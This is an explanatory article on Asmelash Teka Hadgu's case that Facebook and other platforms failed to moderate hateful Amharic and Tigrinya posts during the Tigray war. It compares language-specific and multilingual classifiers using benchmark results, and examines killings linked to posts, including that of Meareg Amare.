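# Asmelash Teka Hadgu on social media moderation and harm in the Tigray war

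## Hadgu, the Tigray war and the moderation of Amharic and Tigrinya

Asmelash Teka Hadgu is a computer scientist from the Tigray region of northern Ethiopia. He argues that social media companies, especially Facebook, leave hateful posts in Amharic and Tigrinya online. Critics say the companies did this throughout the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022. Hadgu believes the companies should build language tools with the communities concerned instead of relying on one AI model for every language.

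Hadgu's argument is about content moderation, which means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding whether to remove, limit or keep them. It is also about low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training AI systems, even if many people speak them.

### Hadgu's work and his record on the war

Hadgu earned his doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover in Germany. There he applied machine learning to scholarly communication, crisis communication and language processing in low-resource settings, according to *Asmelash Teka Hadgu*, his profile at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). He is now co-founder and chief technology officer of Lesan, a translation company, and a part-time fellow at DAIR. As a fellow, he develops the partnership between the two organisations, which aims to produce open-source tools for analysing social media in Tigrinya,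 Tigre, Amharic and other languages that use the Ge'ez script.

Hadgu and Adam Beaudoin founded Lesan, a small for-profit company in Berlin that translates between Amharic, Tigrinya and English. Its training text comes from printed books and magazines as well as the web. Tesfaye (2020), in *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Is Making Web Content Available in Ethiopian Languages*, presented the company to Ethiopian readers two months before the war began. In MIT Solve's *Lesan AI*, an entry for a social enterprise competition, the company reported three full-time staff, eight contract translators and about 100,000 users. Another of its entries, MIT Solve's *Lesan*, mentions that people were using the service to translate local material about the war into English.

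The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who grew up in Ethiopia, founded the research organisation DAIR in 2021. The war contributed to its founding. Gebru was working at Google when the fighting started, and by her account in People of Color in Tech's *Social Media Is Encouraging A New “All-Out War” Between Ethiopia And Eritrea* (2025), she asked colleagues for language technology and basic moderation in languages such as Tigrinya. She was told that AI already removed 95% of the hate speech on Facebook. A month later, she says, Google fired her. DAIR and Lesan became partners in August 2022, when Amha reported the partnership in *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Partners with Timinit’s DAIR* (2022).

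Hadgu has said little in public about the war. His most direct statement is in *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023), an article on the technology news site Rest of World, where he said Facebook is "just full of harmful, hateful content in Amharic and Tigrinya". He gave no count of posts and named no case, and he was describing Facebook as it was some months after the ceasefire. In the same interview he called the shortage of language data the most significant barrier for big technology companies and for anyone else working on these languages. He places less blame on the companies in this second remark, since a shortage of data would hold back even a company that wanted to moderate well.

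Hadgu did not co-write DAIR's main study of wartime moderation, a 2025 conference paper that the institute presents in *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*. He is also not named on DAIR's *Social Media Platforms Are Spreading Violent Warmongering Content Encouraging All-Out War*, a statement that the institute's Social Media Harms Team signed as a group. The team's claims about the platforms in that statement go well beyond anything in his interview. He is connected to this research through its tools. Gebru wrote in 2025 that DAIR had partnered with Lesan to create them.

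### The war of 2020–2022 and the fighting of 2026

The war broke out on 3 November 2020. The federal army of Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed, special forces from the neighbouring Amhara region and Eritrean troops fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which had previously been Ethiopia's dominant party, as CNN's *Tigray War Fast Facts* (2026) notes. The federal government cut Tigray's internet, landlines and mobile networks, and a military siege restricted access to essential services. EEPA's policy brief *The Impact of the Siege and Communication Blackout during Tigray war* (2024) describes the result as an "information black hole" that hid events from the outside world and hindered aid. A peace agreement signed in Pretoria, South Africa, ended the war in November 2022.

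The death toll remains uncertain. DAIR gives a figure of 600,000 to 800,000 without saying who estimated it, and calls the deaths "estimated" and "documented" in the same phrase. *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages*, a profile of DAIR by the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, gives a toll of more than 600,000 civilians, also without saying who estimated it. CNN writes only of thousands dead. These sources also differ in which deaths they include. A civilian total leaves out soldiers, while the World Peace Foundation's *Forgetting Tigray* includes deaths from battle, massacre, hunger and disease, and judges that the toll matches or exceeds that of Gaza, Sudan or Ukraine. The higher figures are better read as an order of magnitude than as a count because they come without a named method.

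How to describe the war is also disputed. New Lines Institute's *Genocide in Tigray* (2024) makes the fullest legal case for using the word "genocide". According to DAIR's summary, it finds a reasonable basis to believe that members of the federal army, the Amhara Special Forces and the Eritrean army committed genocide against Tigrayans. DAIR and the World Peace Foundation also use the word. During the war, according to Media Manipulation Casebook's *Dueling Information Campaigns*, the Ethiopian government and its supporters presented the reported violence as fabricated, exaggerated or the fault of the TPLF. Some scholars distance themselves from the usual terms for the war. Abbink (2026), in *Digital Warfare Transforming Political Rhetoric*, writes of the "so-called" Tigray War and argues that its representation in digital media enhanced the physical war.

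A platform that removes false claims about a massacre has to decide whether the massacre happened, and in the Tigray war one of the warring parties was denying much of the violence while its own internet shutdown kept witnesses offline.

Fighting between federal and Tigrayan forces broke out again on 23 September 2026, and Tigrayan forces reportedly seized the airport at Mekelle, the regional capital. Ethiopia Observer's *Fighting breaks out between the federal government and Tigray regional forces* (2026) reported that a federal adviser accused the TPLF of an all-out offensive into the Afar and Amhara regions, while the TPLF said it was defending Tigray against a federal invasion with drones and artillery. Alliances have shifted since the first war. The TPLF has reportedly joined six other armed groups, including the Amhara militia Fano, and the prime minister's spokesperson says Eritrea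 is funding the coalition.

Within two days, a telecoms disruption had revived fears in Tigray of another blockade, according to AFP's *Heavy fighting, telecoms disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026). ABC News' *Opposition fighters in northern Ethiopia's Tigray withdraw from regional capital* (2026) reported that by 4 October the Tigrayan leaders said they had withdrawn from the capital, which let in federal troops and their allies. On 11 and 12 October, federal forces and an allied Tigrayan force entered the northern towns of Adwa and Axum without a fight, according to RFI's *Éthiopie*.

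### The two languages

Amharic and Tigrinya are Semitic languages. Amharic is the working language of Ethiopia's federal government and several regional states, and has more speakers than any other Semitic language except Arabic, according to *Introducing various Semantic Models for Amharic* (2020). Tigrinya is the language of Tigray and a national language of neighbouring Eritrea. Gaim and Park (2025), in *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya*, estimate that it has about 10 million native speakers; Rest of World gives a little over 7 million. Lesan claims 60 million speakers for the two languages together, which would leave roughly 50 million for Amharic.

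Amharic and Tigrinya share the Ge'ez script, in which each character stands for a consonant and a vowel. Gaim and Park count 249 characters for Tigrinya: 32 base consonants with seven vowel forms each, plus five more sets with five forms each. The script does not mark doubled consonants, although doubling can change a word's meaning. *Qäräbä*, "he approached", and *qärräbä*, "he offered", are spelled the same, so a reader or a program has to tell them apart from context.

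Tigrinya's grammar makes a shortage of text a bigger problem. The language forms words by fitting vowels into a root of consonants and then adding prefixes and suffixes. The root *s-b-r*, for breaking, gives *säbärä* ("he broke"), *yisäbbir* ("he breaks"), *täsäbärä* ("it was broken") and many others. English spreads this information over several common words. Tigrinya text therefore contains far more distinct words, most of them rare, so a program needs more Tigrinya text than English text to learn the same amount.

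Far less text is available in Tigrinya than in Amharic. In *Lesan*, their paper on the translation system, Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin counted 217 Wikipedia articles in Tigrinya and 15,009 in Amharic. Both languages count as low-resource, but Amharic had about seventy times as much text on this measure, and what works for one language may fail for the other. Text labelled as abusive or harmless, which is used to train moderation systems, is scarcer still. The main public collection for Tigrinya in Gaim and Park's survey holds 13,700 comments and dates from 2025, three years after the ceasefire.

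### One post's path through moderation

In one wartime post, a man named Assefa told his readers that victory would be theirs if they could rid their forest of "these thorns". Users shared it more than nine hundred times before someone reported it and Facebook took it down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia*. A platform can apply its rules to a post like this at several stages, and moderation can fail at each one if the platform doesn't cover the post's language.

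A classifier, a program that assigns a post to a category such as hateful or not hateful, first gives each new post a score. The platform may remove a post with a high score at once and send one with a middling score to a human reviewer. A post with a low score stays up, and nobody looks at it unless a user complains. "Thorns" is an innocent word, so to recognize it as hateful, a classifier must have been trained on examples of its use against people in the same language. Some models cannot learn such uses for some Tigrinya words, because they lack some of the language's characters and treat words that contain them as unknown.

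International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, drew on internal Facebook documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. The documents indicate that the company's hate-speech algorithm could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely used languages. The algorithm would probably have missed a post like Assefa's.

Yet the same algorithm accounted for 97% of the hate speech that Facebook removed worldwide. Both things can be true because 97% is a proactive rate, which is the share of the hate speech a platform acted on that its software found before any user reported it. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts. The software finds 97, users report three more, and the platform removes all 100. The proactive rate is 97%, but 900 posts are still online. If Gebru recalls the exchange correctly, her colleagues at Google mistook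 a figure like this for the share of all hate speech that Facebook removed.

When the software misses a post, the platform depends on users to report it, so they need to know the rules and how to use the reporting form. Facebook first translated its community standards into Amharic and Oromo after the riots that followed the killing of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa in 2020. According to Shepherd-Vega's *The consequences of Meta’s multilingual content moderation strategies*, about two-thirds of Ethiopians speak those two languages, out of some 86 in the country. Because Tigray was cut off from the internet during the war, the people whom many of these posts threatened could neither see nor report them. That left reporting to Tigrayans elsewhere and to anyone else who took offence on their behalf.

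A reported post needs a reviewer who can read it. International Crisis Group found that Facebook operated in more than 110 languages but offered moderation in only 70, and that it usually added moderation for new languages in a crisis. According to Foxglove's *2nd Petitioners Supporting Affidavit* (2022), reviewers in Nairobi handled Amharic and Tigrinya posts from anywhere in the world. The affidavit is a claimant's sworn statement in the Kenyan lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, that followed the killing of the academic Meareg Amare. The company told VICE, for *How Facebook Is Stoking a Civil War in Ethiopia*, that over two years it had added staff with local expertise, improved its proactive detection and extended its review capacity to Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Facebook therefore had at least some capacity to review Tigrinya, but the statement doesn't give the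 number of reviewers, so it is hard to judge whether that capacity came close to matching the volume of posts.

The last step is deciding whether to remove the post, limit its spread or keep it. Reading the language is not always enough, because the reviewer also has to know who the "thorns" are and may have only a moment to work it out. A reviewer or classifier that misreads a post can leave up a harmful one or delete a true report of an atrocity. People whose posts are wrongly removed have a reason to complain. But Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) points out that harmful posts in a language the software cannot parse stay up because nothing triggers a review. The platform may never learn that it missed them. Even a correct removal deletes only one copy, and Assefa's words remained in other posts across Facebook after the company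 had deleted the original.

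## Language-specific tools or one model for all languages

A platform whose software misses hateful posts in Amharic and Tigrinya can build separate tools for those languages or improve the one model it uses for all languages. Hadgu favours separate tools. In his 2023 interview with Rest of World, he urged social media companies to do as Lesan does, which is to collect data with a language's speakers and build a system for that language.

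Lesan's history is the best support for Hadgu's view. Tigrinya has little text on the web, but Lesan, a start-up with three full-time employees, turned some Tigrinya books and magazines into training data. A company of Meta's size could do this for many more languages. If so, money could solve the shortage of data that Hadgu called the main barrier. He did not spell out this argument in the interview, but it follows from what he said and what Lesan did.

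### How Lesan built its translator

Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin began with translated books and magazines from media companies, libraries and archives. They added news, blogs, and religious and legal websites that carry the same stories in two languages. Tigrinya speakers helped scan the printed material. The team then built its own software to turn images of pages in the Ge'ez script into text (optical character recognition), and added an editing step to correct its mistakes.

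A translation system learns from pairs of sentences, so the next step was to match sentences in one language with their translations in the other. Lesan's software proposes possible pairs and checks each one with two models that translate in opposite directions. For a Tigrinya sentence *x* and an English sentence *y*, one model calculates P(*y*|*x*), the probability of the English given the Tigrinya, and the other calculates P(*x*|*y*). The software converts each probability into a cross-entropy score, the negative logarithm of the probability, usually divided by the sentence's length. A low score means that the model assigns the translation a high probability. The software uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether the sentences match.

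The team used the matched pairs to train a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It then used back-translation to add text that existed in only one language. For example, if a Tigrinya article has no English version, a first model translates it roughly into English, and the two texts become a new training pair for translating English into Tigrinya. The English may contain errors, but the model learns to produce the Tigrinya, which a person wrote.

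To test the system in 2021, expert evaluators chose 20 short news stories and scored the translations from 0 (completely wrong) to 4 (accurate and fluent). The team shuffled the translations so that the evaluators couldn't tell which system had produced which. The average scores per sentence were:

| Direction | Lesan | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic to English | 2.68 | 2.13 | 2.58 |
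| English to Amharic | 3.25 | 2.57 | 2.98 |
| Tigrinya to English | 2.78 | 2.01 | not tested |
| English to Tigrinya | 2.33 | 2.32 | not tested |
| Tigrinya to Amharic | 1.94 | 1.60 | not tested |
| Amharic to Tigrinya | 1.94 | 1.92 | not tested |

Lesan had a large lead from Tigrinya to English, but it was almost level with Microsoft in both directions into Tigrinya. According to the paper's summary, Lesan outperformed Google and Microsoft in all six directions, although the team compared it with Google in only two. Lesan's developers also organised the test themselves. The MacArthur Foundation has since repeated the claim that Lesan beats both companies, but it cites no newer test, and these scores describe the systems as they were in 2021.

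Later research on translation supports part of Hadgu's case. Teklehaymanot, Gidey and Nejdl (2025), in *Low-Resource English—Tigrinya MT*, found that multilingual models sometimes confuse Tigrinya with Amharic because the two share a script. They gave a multilingual model a tokenizer made for Tigrinya, which splits text into pieces for the model to read, and trained the model further on English and Tigrinya sentence pairs. It did substantially better than multilingual models without that preparation. The language-specific work helped, but it adapted a multilingual model and used sentence pairs from No Language Left Behind, Meta's translation project.

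### From translation to moderation

Printed text is good training data for news translation but poor training data for a moderation tool, because people don't write comments in the style of a magazine, and many use a different script. Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* that about 64% of the Tigrinya YouTube comments they collected contained Tigrinya in Latin letters, which users spell however they like. A classifier trained only on scanned Ge'ez pages would never have seen such spellings.

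Hadgu's more recent work is closer to everyday language. He told the MacArthur Foundation that by scraping the web "we would miss the full range of populations in Tigray". Lesan instead pays Tigrayans for their knowledge of different dialects and treats them as partners. It has gathered colloquial speech and dialect data that Hadgu says nobody can find online. These data could help a classifier recognise regional insults, though Hadgu was talking about translation.

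Social media companies already hold the most useful text for moderation, their users' posts. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua, and many criticised the companies for restricting researchers' access to posts. A specialist who had worked at Meta said its trust and safety team put the United States first. A Quechua linguist recalled that Google, when approached about building text collections, proposed that the linguists work as volunteers. None of the interviews concerned an Ethiopian language, but they suggest that Hadgu was too generous when he called scarce data the main barrier for big companies. Facebook had plenty of Amharic and Tigrinya posts but needed people to label them, which it could have paid for.

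Rest of World reported in 2023 that Lesan and DAIR planned to apply Hadgu's approach in an open-source tool that would identify Ethiopian languages and detect harmful speech in them. As of December 2026, there is no sign that they have released the tool or published accuracy figures for it. The evidence on whether language-specific moderation works therefore comes from other researchers' classifiers.

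### The companies' case for one model

If every language on Facebook had a separate tool, each tool would need its own text, labels and speakers, and updates whenever slang changed. Lesan's translator covers two Ethiopian languages. Under Hadgu's approach, speakers of Ethiopia's other languages would have no tool until someone built one, while a multilingual model could offer them at least some protection immediately.

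Meta said that engineers could train XLM-R, a multilingual model it presented in 2019, in one language and then use it in others without additional data. This technique is called cross-lingual transfer. Engineers first train a model to predict missing words in text from many languages. In the process, it learns to represent sentences with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, even across languages. Engineers then train it on English posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. If an Amharic post produces numbers like those of the hateful English posts, the model labels it hateful too, even though its training included no labelled Amharic posts.

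In 2021 Meta announced Few-Shot Learner, a system for more than 100 languages. The company said the system could identify and act on harmful content with little or no precedent on the platform. Such a system would be especially useful at the start of a war, when new insults spread before anyone has labelled examples of them.

Meta's evidence that its systems worked was weaker. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told a congressional hearing in 2021 that the company used AI to identify over 95% of hate speech content. This appears to be a proactive rate, the share of removed posts that software found before users reported them, which excludes hateful posts that nobody found. Such a rate can rise as moderation gets worse. Suppose a platform removes 100 hateful posts, 95 that its software found first and five that users reported. If those users lose their internet connection, as people in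 Tigray did, the platform removes only 95 posts and its proactive rate rises from 95% to 100%.

### Objections to cross-lingual transfer

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, criticised the multilingual approach in a 2023 report by Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), they found that developers train multilingual models on far more English than any other language and that the models work substantially better in English. A model that learned about racism from American posts may apply American ideas of it to an ethnic conflict elsewhere, and so may miss hateful posts and flag harmless ones. In Basque, for instance, the word for dove, *uso*, is also a slur against feminine-presenting men. English texts associate doves with peace, so a model that relies on English may miss the slur.

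The report also described a problem with the Ge'ez script, in which Tigrinya is written. A model reads text by matching it against a fixed list of characters and word pieces. If a Ge'ez character is missing from the list, the model may replace the whole word with a marker for "unknown". An insult and a greeting that both contain the missing character then look identical to the model, and more training on English can't separate them. Many newer models avoid the marker by breaking unfamiliar characters into bytes, the units in which computers store text, but they have to assemble each Ge'ez word from many small fragments. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to add Amharic and Tigrinya words to an existing model's list and train it on more text, in this case about 129,000 lines of Amharic and 141,000 of Tigrinya. That text came from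 a collection of undocumented origin, whereas Lesan knows who supplied its dialect data.

Nicholas told Rest of World that a multilingual model "can't understand Amharic without the intermediary of English". He also found it "very convenient" that the companies considered the most scalable solution to be the best one. His objection to relying on English is strongest when all the labelled posts are in English. But engineers can also train a multilingual model on labelled Amharic posts, and this compromise does well in recent tests. CDT drew no conclusions about Meta's systems or the Tigray war, and Meta publishes too little about its performance in each language for outsiders to check.

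### Tests on Tigrinya, Amharic and Oromo

The most detailed test for Tigrinya is TiALD, a benchmark that Gaim, Song and colleagues built from YouTube comments. Nine native speakers labelled 13,717 comments as abusive or not abusive. The researchers then tested models on 900 comments, half of them abusive. They trained five smaller models on the labelled comments and prompted four general-purpose models with instructions, with or without a few examples. The table shows the best scores that three of the trained models and the two commercial general-purpose models achieved using only the comment text. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed abuse and false alarms into one number out of 100.

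| Model | Languages | Preparation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRoBERTa | Tigrinya only | trained on labelled comments | 86.7 |
| Afro-XLMR | 76 African languages | trained on labelled comments | 85.4 |
| XLM-R | 100 languages | trained on labelled comments | 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | general-purpose | a few examples | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | a few examples | 72.1 |

The Tigrinya-only model performed best, which supports Hadgu's position. It correctly classified about 50 more of the 900 comments than XLM-R, Meta's multilingual model. It beat Afro-XLMR, a version of XLM-R adapted to African languages, by only 11 comments, too few to show that a model needs to be limited to Tigrinya.

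The comparison with the general-purpose models is harder to interpret, because the smaller models learned from more than 12,000 labelled comments. Claude's score rose from 59.2 to 79.3 when the prompt included a few examples, so its lower score may have been due as much to a lack of Tigrinya examples as to its general-purpose design. Similarly, on AfriHate, a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, multilingual models trained on the tweets scored 74.5, and GPT-4o with a few examples scored 18 points lower.

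Even TiRoBERTa would make many mistakes on a real platform. Half of the test comments were abusive, but 14.3% of the comments that Gaim and colleagues picked at random were. If the model were right 86.7% of the time on both abusive and harmless comments, then out of 1,000 random comments it would flag about 124 abusive ones and 114 harmless ones. If the platform removed them all without human review, almost half of the removals would be wrong. The benchmark also focuses on open abuse, so a high score doesn't show that a model would catch a coded threat such as the wartime post about "thorns".

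Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on posts closer to those at issue in the war. The sample contained 838 posts from Facebook, X and TikTok between 2020 and 2025, 470 in Amharic and 368 in Afan Oromo, and some were about the Tigray conflict. Google's Perspective, a widely used tool that scores comments for toxicity, could not score any of the posts because it supports neither language. When Chala gave it human translations into English, it scored 687 posts but identified only 52 of the 502 hateful ones among them. This supports CDT's objection to using English as an intermediary, since the tool missed most of the hateful posts even with good translations.

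Afro-XLMR did much better after training on labelled Amharic tweets from AfriHate. It found 64% of the hateful Amharic posts, and 91% of the posts it flagged were hateful, for an F1 of 75 out of 100. Amharic mBERT, a classifier made specifically for Amharic, found 56% and had an F1 of 68. But developers had adapted it from a multilingual model too, and the two classifiers probably learned from different labelled posts. The comparison therefore shows that a multilingual base can work well with local data, but not whether it is better than a language-specific one.

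Amharic mBERT had a reported F1 of 92 on posts similar to its training data, 24 points higher than on Chala's sample. TiRoBERTa might also lose accuracy on posts from other platforms or periods, since the TiALD test comments came from the same collection as its training data.

On Afan Oromo, Afro-XLMR found only 17% of the hateful posts. Chala attributes the drop to a lack of training data, and according to the notes to the results, the model had learned only from labelled Amharic posts. The test therefore measured cross-lingual transfer from Amharic to an unrelated-looking language in a different script, and transfer failed. Better Amharic data alone would not have protected Oromo speakers, which supports Hadgu's call to work on each language. But his approach would require labelling posts in every language.

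Chala's classifiers rarely flagged harmless posts, but most of the harmless posts they did flag were counterspeech, or posts answering hate. Afro-XLMR, for example, flagged 20 harmless Amharic posts, and 17 of them were counterspeech. The study did not test Meta's internal systems or cover Tigrinya.

Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, did include Tigrinya. They gave general-purpose models 1,000 posts in each language, half of them hateful, with six labelled examples in the prompt. GPT-4o classified 87.8% of the English posts correctly, but its accuracy was close to chance in Oromo (51%), Amharic (50.4%) and Tigrinya (47.2%). Mistral-7B, a small open model, had the highest F1 in all three Ethiopian languages, but it scored 67.3 in Amharic by flagging nearly every post as hateful. Flagging every post would have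 scored 66.7. Some rows of results for two other models are identical, which suggests a copying error, so those figures deserve little weight.

These results count strongly against using such models without further training, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test a language-specific tool for comparison. The results are also hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 72% accuracy in Tigrinya on TiALD. Part of the gap may come from the task, since Ibrahim and colleagues asked the models to identify hate speech against protected groups, while TiALD covers abuse of any kind. In *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that Ethiopia's AI policy should do more to include the country's languages and prevent misuse of AI.

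Some practitioners already combine the two approaches. Code for Africa's *Ethiopia Election Monitoring Dashboard* searches posts for 1,335 known terms and runs an Afro-XLMR model that its developers trained further to judge context in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. People who know the languages can update the list when new insults appear, and because the model is shared, they don't have to build everything from scratch.

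### Results for newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from early 2025, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since then. No one seems to have published a test of late-2026 models on hateful posts in Amharic or Tigrinya, so we can't tell from the older models' low scores what a company could achieve with one today.

Results on other tasks are mixed. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0, a Google model, sorted Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones. This favours the companies, though recognising that a text is about politics is much easier than recognising a veiled threat. In *Tigrinya Number Verbalization* (2026), researchers asked six newer models to write out numbers, dates and times in Tigrinya. Claude Opus 4.5 got 65 of 100 right, Gemini 3 Flash 44 and GPT-5.2 only 17. The task has little to do with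 hate speech, but the range of scores suggests that at the start of 2026, a model's strong performance in English still did not reliably predict how well it handled Tigrinya.

Developers have begun to measure these gaps themselves. In its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AI company Anthropic included for the first time a comparison of the model's accuracy in English and in several low-resource languages. Researchers are also building small safety classifiers for African languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) tests a classifier with 270 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) against Google's ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion, in ten African languages. The classifiers trained for the project still performed better on English data than on African-language data.

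## Whether moderation failures contributed to violence, and what would have prevented it

Better tools for Amharic and Tigrinya could have saved lives in the Tigray war only if Facebook and other platforms left calls for violence online, poor language technology was a main reason those posts stayed up, and removing them could have stopped some of the violence. Strong evidence shows that the posts stayed online, but the evidence that removing them would have prevented killings is weaker. Some of the best-documented cases also involve failures of staffing and judgement that a better classifier would not have fixed.

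### Posts that Facebook left online

In June 2020, a few months before the war, Facebook employees found "significant gaps" in the data the company used to spot harmful posts in the countries most at risk, including Ethiopia. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) compiles, mostly from press reports, this and other findings from the Facebook Papers, the internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked. In 2020 the company had no hate-speech classifier for Ethiopia, and its automated removal system could not read the local script. Staff also acknowledged that language barriers kept Ethiopian users from reporting posts.

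Facebook put Amharic and Oromo on a list of languages to add to its automated systems in the first half of 2021, when the war was already months old. In another document from that year, staff judged Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and rated the company's capacity to respond at zero out of three. According to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*, the leaked documents also show that Facebook's systems for finding and limiting harmful posts supported only two of Ethiopia's languages. These were presumably Amharic and Oromo, which would leave out Tigrinya.

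DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, reported in *Influential Ethiopian social media accounts stoke violence along ethnic lines* (2021) that calls for violence against particular ethnic groups had filled social media since the war began. Timnit Gebru told Amnesty International that the worst period was around October 2021, and that even explicit calls for killing stayed up for days after users reported them.

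In a Facebook post in July 2021, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed, who had about 4.5 million followers there, called the Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer". Users shared the post more than 8,000 times, and it was still online in October 2023. Meta removed another of his posts, which urged citizens to take up any weapon they had and "bury" the Tigrayan forces. Abiy named the fighters in both posts, so people can dispute whether he was inciting hatred of an ethnic group. But Tigrayan civilians told Amnesty that people used the same words for them, and a former moderator said that the phrase "daytime hyenas" spread in the same way after Abiy used it.

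Meta disagrees with Amnesty's findings. In a September 2023 letter to Amnesty, the company listed much the same additions to its staff, detection software and review languages that it had described to VICE, and said it had also simplified its reporting tools. When Amnesty sent its specific allegations a month later, Meta declined to discuss them because of pending litigation. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta says it treats Ethiopia as a high priority although less than 10% of the population uses Facebook.

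Meta's account doesn't contradict the leaked documents, since most of the improvements it describes date from 2021 or later. According to Amnesty, a contractor called Sama employed about 25 moderators in Nairobi to review posts from Ethiopia. If just under a tenth of Ethiopia's 117 million people used Facebook, each moderator was responsible for more than 400,000 users. The evidence shows that Facebook left up dangerous posts, including some that users had reported, but not what share of all inciting posts it missed.

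### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with more than 50,000 followers, posted his photograph and said that he was hiding at the university and had carried out "abuses". The next day the page named his neighbourhood and accused him of helping with massacres and TPLF attacks and of stealing huge sums. Commenters called him a snake, and some asked why people were warning him on Facebook instead of going to his house.

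His son, Abrham Meareg, heard about the posts from a friend and reported them to Facebook repeatedly from 14 October, but had received no answer by 3 November, when a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him outside his house. Facebook replied on 11 November, eight days after the killing, and according to Goldberg told Abrham that the posts violated its standards. Abrham says one of the posts was still circulating in December 2022.

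Facebook therefore had twenty days between the first report and the murder. The link between the posts and the killers is harder to establish. Abrham wasn't there, but he says neighbours told him that the attackers repeatedly referred to the Facebook post while keeping people from giving first aid. The professor's widow says the police told her that the attackers had called him "junta", a word that commenters had also used. This proves little, because the prime minister had made "junta" a common word for Tigrayans. The neighbours' account is much stronger evidence, but it has reached the public second-hand, and no court has examined the witnesses.

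In December 2022 Abrham sued Meta in Kenya, where Sama's moderators worked. The other claimants are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who researched human rights abuses for Amnesty, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They allege that Facebook's recommendation system amplified posts that incited violence (The Star, *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence*, 2025). They want the court to order changes to the system, more moderators, and two funds for victims, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) put at a total of £1.8 billion.

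Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service send such disputes to US courts. On 3 April 2025 the High Court let the case go ahead. The judge reasoned that Facebook had a review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). According to Global Freedom of Expression's legal summary, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), the court held that it could not dismiss claims about fundamental rights while the facts were in dispute, and it sent the case to a bench of several judges.

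That ruling settled where the claimants may sue, but not whether Facebook amplified the posts or whether the posts led to the murder. Katiba Institute, one of the claimants, nonetheless treats the harm done by Facebook's "toxic algorithms" as a fact in its statement *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case* (2025). Amnesty International (2025) reported that Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal as soon as the judge had ruled. In October 2026 the claimants' supporters were still waiting for the Court of Appeal to decide on jurisdiction. The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November on whether the claimants may add new evidence, which Meta opposes.

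### Whether earlier removal would have prevented killings

If Facebook had deleted both posts on 14 October, it might well have lowered the risk to Meareg. The posts would have stopped reaching new readers almost three weeks before the attack, and the page's followers would have had less time to urge each other on. But readers would already have had five days to see the posts, and Meareg was a well-known man whose colleagues and neighbours knew where to find him. How much removal would have lowered the risk depends on when the killers saw the posts and what else they had heard, which nobody has publicly established.

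Amnesty documents a second killing, where removing posts earlier looks less likely to have helped. In December 2020 several Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman in the Oromia region, of supporting an Oromo rebel army. Nearly two years later, men whom his family believes were Fano militiamen killed him and his son Dawit in their home. Relatives who were present said the killers repeated the accusations from Facebook, but the killers could have heard them elsewhere in the intervening time. His family learned of the posts only after his death, so they could not have reported them. A hate-speech classifier could easily have missed the post that Amnesty reviewed, because it contained no slur or open threat. Its writer listed the names of supposed collaborators and asked readers to pass them to the intelligence service.

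Threats that force someone into hiding are a simpler case, because the post itself does much of the harm. The journalist Lucy Kassa left Ethiopia for Nairobi in early 2021 after threats, some of them physical. That May, an account with more than 200,000 followers published her photograph and called for her arrest. Commenters wrote that people should stone or rape her, and she fled again. Deleting the post within hours would not have made her safe from the Ethiopian government, but it would have reduced the number of threats she saw and the number of strangers who saw her photograph.

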